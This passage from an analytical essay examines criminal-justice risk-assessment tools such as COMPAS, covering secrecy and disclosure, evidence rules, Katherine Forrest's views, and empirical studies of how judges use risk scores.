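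Forrest's September 2019 webcast covered Fourth and Sixth Amendment issues. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches and seizures, so it is more relevant to police software than to a score at sentencing. The Sixth gives defendants trial rights including the right to a lawyer and the right to confront the witnesses against them. NOVA's narrator noted that nobody can put an algorithm on the witness stand. But courts generally apply the right to confront witnesses at trial, not at sentencing, and Loomis based his case on due process. In her article and the NOVA clips, Forrest does not discuss how either amendment would apply to a risk score.

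### Secret tools and complex tools

Disclosure would help judges and defendants understand a tool whose workings are hidden only by secrecy. It would do little if the tool is too complex to follow, because a defendant who receives millions of numbers from a neural network still cannot tell why the score was high.

Companies have a plausible reason for secrecy. Northpointe sells COMPAS, and a rival could copy a published formula. *The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) describes a Pennsylvania appeals court that accepted this argument in 2012 for software that interprets mixtures of several people's DNA. The court reasoned that "it would not be possible to market" the program if anyone could have it for free. Secrecy might also stop defendants from tailoring their answers to the COMPAS questionnaire, though they could not change their criminal records.

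The Wisconsin court did not hold that a company's interest in secrecy outweighs a defendant's rights. It rejected Loomis's claim because it found that he had seen enough to satisfy due process, so it did not need to weigh the two. Garrett, a law professor, and Rudin, a computer scientist, write that the court dismissed his claims while emphasising "the proprietary nature of COMPAS". But secrecy appears in Bradley's opinion for the court as part of Loomis's complaint and in one of the warnings to judges.

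Courts can also protect a trade secret without hiding it from the defence. In State v. Pickett (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a defendant could examine the source code of a DNA program under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. The lawyer Rebecca Wexler, whom Currier quotes in *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail*, says developers often refuse to disclose details even on those terms. The risk of copying justifies restricting access to the formula but is a weak reason for refusing all access.

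For complex tools, Garrett and Rudin propose a different remedy, a right to what they call "glass box" AI. They distinguish a transparent model, whose formula is available, from an interpretable one, whose calculations a person can follow. They want courts and agencies to use interpretable models throughout criminal justice, including outside trials. A government that wanted to use anything else would have to show a compelling reason and detailed evidence that the other model performed better. They do not accept software that explains a model's result afterwards as a substitute, because the explanation may not match what the model did.

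Garrett and Rudin reject the usual objection that simple models are less accurate when it is applied to risk scores, which use facts that fit in a table, such as ages and numbers of arrests. Neural networks are better with raw data such as images and sound, but they have shown no advantage in predicting recidivism. One possible reason is that reoffending depends so much on chance that many different models predict it about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

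They give the example of a rule that predicts a new arrest within two years for three groups: anyone with more than three prior crimes, men aged 18 to 20, and people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior crimes. It predicts no arrest for everyone else, and researchers found such a model as accurate as COMPAS. If each earlier arrest counts as a prior crime, the rule predicts that the county's 41-year-old, who has four, will be arrested again and that its 22-year-old, who has one, will not. Each man can see which facts decided his result. The rule still predicts arrests rather than crimes, so it has the weakness Forrest finds in arrest data.

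Garrett and Rudin have a strong case for using simple tools to score risk, because governments would apparently lose no accuracy. For COMPAS, disclosing the formula may be enough, because it is based mainly on standard regression and an expert could probably follow it.

### What a defendant needs besides the formula

Garrett and Rudin give an example of disclosure exposing a tool's flaws. New York City's medical examiner used a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool to interpret DNA mixtures. In one prosecution, the state's expert was ready to tell jurors that a mixture was 972,000 times more probable if it came from the defendant and two unknown people than if it came from three unknown people. The trial judge excluded the result in 2015, partly because defence experts could not use the program, but other New York courts admitted its results. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the release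 of the code. Experts found serious flaws, including in how the program grouped people by race, and the medical examiner's office stopped using it.

The code was useful because people with the right training examined it. Courts sometimes refuse to pay for an expert when a defendant cannot afford one. Loomis's expert, Thompson, testified only after Loomis was sentenced, and much of his testimony was about information that nobody could give him.

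An expert also needs validation data, the results of testing the tool on people whose cases the designers did not use to build it. The studies before the Wisconsin court conflicted. A 2012 New York study found COMPAS satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted recidivism there. A 2010 study for the same system found COMPAS reliable, although its violence scale fell short of the usual standard. Bradley wrote that the court was not in a position to judge the research.

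Publishing a tool does not ensure that anyone has justified its design. The First Step Act of 2018 led to a new risk tool for federal prisoners. Garrett and Rudin report that neither its developers nor the Justice Department justified the thresholds between risk levels, and that the developers later disclosed design errors.

It would be wasteful for every defendant to pay for a new study of the same tool. A state could instead publish the formula and a local validation study, and update the study as the state's population changes. Most defendants would then only have to check their own answers and the arithmetic. Those who wanted to challenge the tool itself would still need a judge willing to hear them, which the rules of evidence do not guarantee at sentencing.

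### Evidence rules and the law in late 2026

At a trial, a judge must decide whether scientific evidence is good enough for the jury to hear. Under the Daubert standard, which federal courts and most states use, the judge asks whether the method is reliable, for instance whether anyone has tested it and what its error rate is. Under the older Frye standard, the judge asks whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. Rakoff doubts that COMPAS would pass either test, because its secrecy leaves so much unknown about its design, testing and error rate. He points out, though, that current law requires no such rigour when judges set bail or choose a sentence. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail Daubert, but the court declined to consider the argument because Wisconsin's rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

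The federal rules mostly do not apply there either, so a recent federal proposal would have been of limited help to defendants like Loomis. Proposed Rule 707 would have required courts to find that "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness met the reliability requirements for expert testimony, according to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The Justice Department argued that the existing rule on experts already covers AI evidence, according to *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026).

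In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the proposal. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version is now more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a conference with technical experts for October, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. In an abstract that Solum reproduces in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says the states have not agreed on a solution of their own.

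Loomis remains the best-known ruling on risk scores at sentencing, though only Wisconsin's courts have to follow it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the defendant's appeal in 2017, and Rakoff writes that other courts have since allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores.

Courts have divided over other software. New York's highest court accepted a secret DNA program as reliable in 2022, though its developer had taken part in many of the validation studies. But in State v. Arteaga (2023), a New Jersey appeals court supported a defendant's request for a face recognition program's identity, design and specifications, and for the database used for the match. Both cases concerned evidence of who committed a crime, so neither settles what a defendant may learn about a forecast at sentencing.

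## How far should a prediction influence a human judge?

Even if full disclosure showed a judge where a score came from, the judge would still have to decide how much it should count. Forrest asks in her article whether machines could remove unwanted sentencing disparities, so that courts treat defendants with similar profiles alike. In January 2024 she told Benjamin that tools with "the correct data" could make judges' decisions more consistent. But she also insisted in that interview that, now and for a long time to come, a human must find the facts and a human judge must set the penalty.

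Courts that use risk assessment tools already meet Forrest's requirement that a human make the final decision, so it demands little of them. A judge could meet it while sending everyone labeled "high risk" to prison, or while ignoring the score. The requirement rules out sentencing by machine but doesn't specify how much weight a judge may give the machine's prediction. Her reasons for the requirement are more informative on that question.

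### Is AI utilitarian?

Utilitarianism holds that the right choice is the one that produces the most total welfare, counting everyone's equally. Forrest told Benjamin that AI "by its nature, reduces to a utilitarian theory of justice". As she explains it, AI looks for patterns in data and gives the most weight to whatever is most prevalent, so it does what is good for the majority even when that hurts a minority. The Constitution rests on individual liberties, such as freedom from unreasonable searches. When these tools let the majority determine what happens to the minority, they move the law away from that foundation, so humans must keep the decisions about guilt and punishment.

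Predicting from patterns is not in itself utilitarian, because a prediction contains no measure of anyone's welfare. The invented county's tool gives the 41-year-old a 60% chance of a new arrest. Suppose a utilitarian official treats an arrest as a crime, and puts the harm of imprisoning the man at 10 units and the harm of a new crime at 20. Prison would prevent an expected harm of 0.6 × 20 = 12 units, which is more than 10, so the official imprisons him. If the official put the harm of a crime at 15, the expected harm would be 9, and the man would go free. A judge who thinks punishment should depend only on what the man has done would ignore the 60%. The prediction is the same in all three cases, and the difference comes from the decision-makers' values. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) likewise describes the decision to predict, the choice of outcome and the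 choice of accuracy measure as "normative exercises".

Utilitarianism also differs from majority rule, because it would reject a policy that gave 90 people a small benefit if the harm to the other 10 was large enough.

Forrest is also wrong that the most common pattern gets the most weight. If only 50 of the county's 1,000 people had three or more earlier arrests, that history would still add 30 percentage points to their predicted risk, provided they were later arrested that much more often. Her own example, the disproportionate arrest of young Black men, is a pattern about a minority.

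Her point about majorities can be improved. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people live in a town, where a missed court date goes with a 10-point rise in the chance of a new arrest. The other 100 live in the countryside, where people miss court because there is no bus, and a missed date makes no difference to the chance of arrest. If missed dates are equally common in both places, a regression that ignores where people live will estimate the effect at about 9 points. That is nearly right for the town but far too high for the countryside. The designers could fix this by estimating the effect separately for each place, but only if they noticed the problem.

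Forrest's complaint that a person is judged by a group's record is also still valid. The 60% figure describes people with the same points as the 41-year-old, and he cannot prove that he will be among those who are not arrested again. Loomis made a similar complaint and lost because his score was only one factor among several.

Unaided judges generalise from groups too. Rakoff writes in The New York Review of Books that before the tools arrived, most judges simply looked at a defendant's age and criminal history, which he calls "educated guesswork at best". A hearing lets the defendant raise facts that are not on file. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse as an example of something a judge can consider and a tool cannot, but they add that a defendant's demeanour or the judge's fatigue can distort the judge's prediction. A hearing may therefore make the prediction better or worse. Forrest's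 argument for a human judge is stronger if it rests on the defendant's right to have someone listen before deciding the punishment, a right that does not depend on who predicts best.

### Prison for predicted crimes

Rakoff makes a more basic objection in The New York Review of Books, where he writes that adding prison time because of hypothetical future crimes is "fundamentally unfair". Better data would not answer this, since the person would still serve extra time for something he had not done. Forrest hopes for more accurate tools, but Rakoff worries that much better algorithms would lead judges to emphasize incapacitation too much, at the expense of alternatives to prison that might help defendants stop offending.

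When Rakoff raised the point with the UVA Law panel, Eaglin answered that supporters of the tools regard longer sentences as a misuse. They offer the tools mainly to identify low-risk people whom courts can keep out of prison. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) describes a theory of punishment that could allow this. Under Norval Morris's "limiting retributivism", what the offender deserves for the crime determines the upper limit on a sentence, and perhaps a lower one. Within that range, a judge may consider consequences such as the risk of reoffending. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafts as a guide for state legislatures, takes a similar approach and recommends using the tools to find low-risk offenders for reduced sentences.

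Limiting retributivism protects defendants from sentences out of proportion to their crimes, but it does not fully answer Rakoff. If the range is three to six years, a judge can still add three years to someone's sentence because of a prediction.

### Tools compared with unaided judges

The case for the tools starts with how much judges differ. Alex Chohlas-Wood, then executive director of the Stanford Computational Policy Lab, told the UVA Law panel about a gap similar to the one Jung and colleagues found, in which one judge released 50% of defendants before trial and another released 90%. The gap remained after his lab adjusted for differences between the cases, so a defendant's freedom could depend heavily on which judge was sitting. He argued that a tool could make judges' decisions more consistent. If its workings were public, people could also see how the court measured risk, which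 is more than they can learn by watching a judge decide.

He attached a condition that Forrest might accept. A court must first decide whether it wants to use prison to prevent reoffending. If it does, he thinks risk assessment tools are generally very good, but if the aim is rehabilitation he considers them "a pretty poor tool".

In his review of Forrest's book, Henderson shares her dislike of companies hiding their algorithms for profit, which he calls "anathema to our ideals of public trial". But he insists on a comparison with real judges and argues that having too few numbers does as much damage as having too many. He quotes Justice Michael Donnelly of the Ohio Supreme Court, who says that sentences can depend more on "the proclivities of the judge you're assigned to" than on the rule of law. Henderson also objects to Forrest's loose use of "artificial intelligence". Most of the tools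 are intelligent "in only the crudest sense", he writes, and each needs scientific evaluation in the setting where courts use it.

According to a review in Jotwell, Henderson and Kiel Brennan-Marquez have written that some kinds of automated judging should not happen at all. Henderson and Forrest therefore agree that there should be limits, and their dispute is mainly about how to evaluate the tools that advise a human judge.

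Comparing tools with real judges is difficult because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, and because a judge may have reasons other than risk for jailing someone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues that largely solved both problems. It used bail decisions in a place where the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, and where cases went at random to judges of differing leniency. The judges released defendants with an estimated risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with an estimated risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk rather than concentrating on the riskiest.

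In a simulation, Kleinberg's algorithm reduced crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. This is good evidence that some judges predict poorly, but the algorithm was much more elaborate than the tools courts normally use. Another study in the same review compared judges' bail decisions with the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that courts do use. The tool had the higher false positive rate, which suggests that its cash bail recommendations were needlessly harsh. Henderson is therefore right that each tool should be compared separately with the judges who would use it.

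The Kleinberg result also applies better to bail than to sentencing. At that bail hearing, the judge's only legal task was to make a prediction. A sentencing judge must also consider what the defendant deserves, which better forecasting cannot determine.

### Forrest on judges' own use of AI

Forrest has also spoken about judges who consult AI. At an event called "The Future of Adjudication", she said that AI "is of us, but not actually us", according to an undated column by David Lat. She explained that legal codes rest on moral rules people have agreed on over time, and that not every developer tries to build AI that reflects those rules. She also warned of "model drift", in which a model comes to behave in ways its designers never wanted. A fixed points table cannot drift, though it can go out of date. Forrest was still optimistic about AI as an aid to human judges.

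Forrest told Politico in October 2025 that judges had "managed to reconcile" the efficiencies of earlier technologies with their risks, according to Paul, Weiss' *Judges Have Always Adapted to New Technologies, Katherine Forrest Tells Politico* (2025). She was more guarded in her January 2026 Q&A, as quoted by Paul, Weiss, saying that judges must keep to their "independent, human discretion" as AI makes it quicker to generate "predictive outcomes for fact patterns". She was talking about judges in general, but the warning would cover one who asks a chatbot how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

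How well judges can exercise that discretion may depend on their training. In Law360's undated article *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*, Forrest said she sees "incredibly high variability" in the training and tools available to judges. Her impression was that only a shrinking minority of them still try public tools such as ChatGPT.

### What judges do with the scores

Virginia offers some of the best evidence on whether judges rely too much on scores. In 2002 it adopted a scoring tool statewide for people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud whom its guidelines would otherwise send to prison or jail. If a person scores below a cutoff, the tool recommends an alternative, such as probation or treatment, which the judge is free to ignore. The state has tested the tool on its own offenders. The tool is also simple and public, so secrecy cannot explain how judges react to it.

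Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below and just above the score cutoff under which a risk assessment tool recommended an alternative to prison or jail. The two groups are nearly alike except for the recommendation, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff is probably an effect of the tool. People just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores clearly influenced judges, though fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one.

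Stevenson and Doleac estimated the tool's effect by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants before and after it was introduced. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, because longer terms for people with high scores offset shorter terms for people with low ones. Virginia had adopted the tool to keep people out of prison, yet some defendants apparently served more time because of a prediction, which Rakoff considers unfair. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

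The results were disappointing partly because judges were lenient with young defendants. Youth raises a risk score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The increase was 15 points in a simulation in which judges always followed the tool. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Judges' departures from the tool therefore partly reflected judgments about blame, the kind Forrest wants a human to make.

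Discretion also had a drawback, as judges used alternative sentences at very different rates. Garrett and Monahan examined Virginia's sentencing records for the 2016 financial year, when 42% of people with low-risk scores received an alternative sentence. The share ranged from 7% to 85% between judges. Some of that variation may reflect different defendants or a lack of local treatment programmes, but it is hard to reconcile with Chohlas-Wood's hope that an open tool would make judges more consistent.

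Garrett and Monahan also sent a survey to all 161 of the state's circuit judges, and 85 replied. Eight in ten thought judges should consider the risk of reoffending when sentencing people for drug and property crimes. About half always or almost always considered the tool's result, and about a third relied mainly on their own experience. One judge reported paying very little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." New judges' training on the tool consisted of two slides. Seven in ten said the alternatives to prison in their area were less than adequate, so some judges who trusted a low score may have had nowhere suitable to send the defendant.

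The wider evidence also shows small effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report on the first randomised field trial of a risk assessment tool in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but their rates of false positives and false negatives for reoffending did not differ significantly from those in cases without it. The 70% is weak evidence that judges relied on the recommendation, since they may have reached the same view independently. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

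Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects and that the evidence does not suggest judges rely on them too much. This counts against the fear that judges will generally defer to a machine. But in the Virginia courts where the tool seemed to influence judges most, Stevenson and Doleac found that sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants. This happened partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

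A score can also affect a judge without replacing the judge's own prediction. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, found in an experiment that seeing risk scores changed how people weighed risk. This effect is close to Rakoff's worry about incapacitation, and a judge affected in this way could still override the tool often. The court studies cover mostly simple tools, so they do not rule out Rakoff's prediction about much better algorithms. They also do not test Forrest's 2026 warning about AI that judges consult for themselves.

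Requiring judges to explain themselves might make their use of scores more consistent, but the evidence is mixed. Garrett and Monahan surveyed Virginia judges, and six in ten thought alternative sentences would become more common if judges had to give written reasons for refusing them to low-risk defendants. Two-thirds opposed the idea, and several complained about the extra work. In 2013, Kentucky's highest court imposed a similar requirement on judges who demanded cash bail from defendants with low or moderate scores, but some judges simply wrote "flight risk" or "danger".
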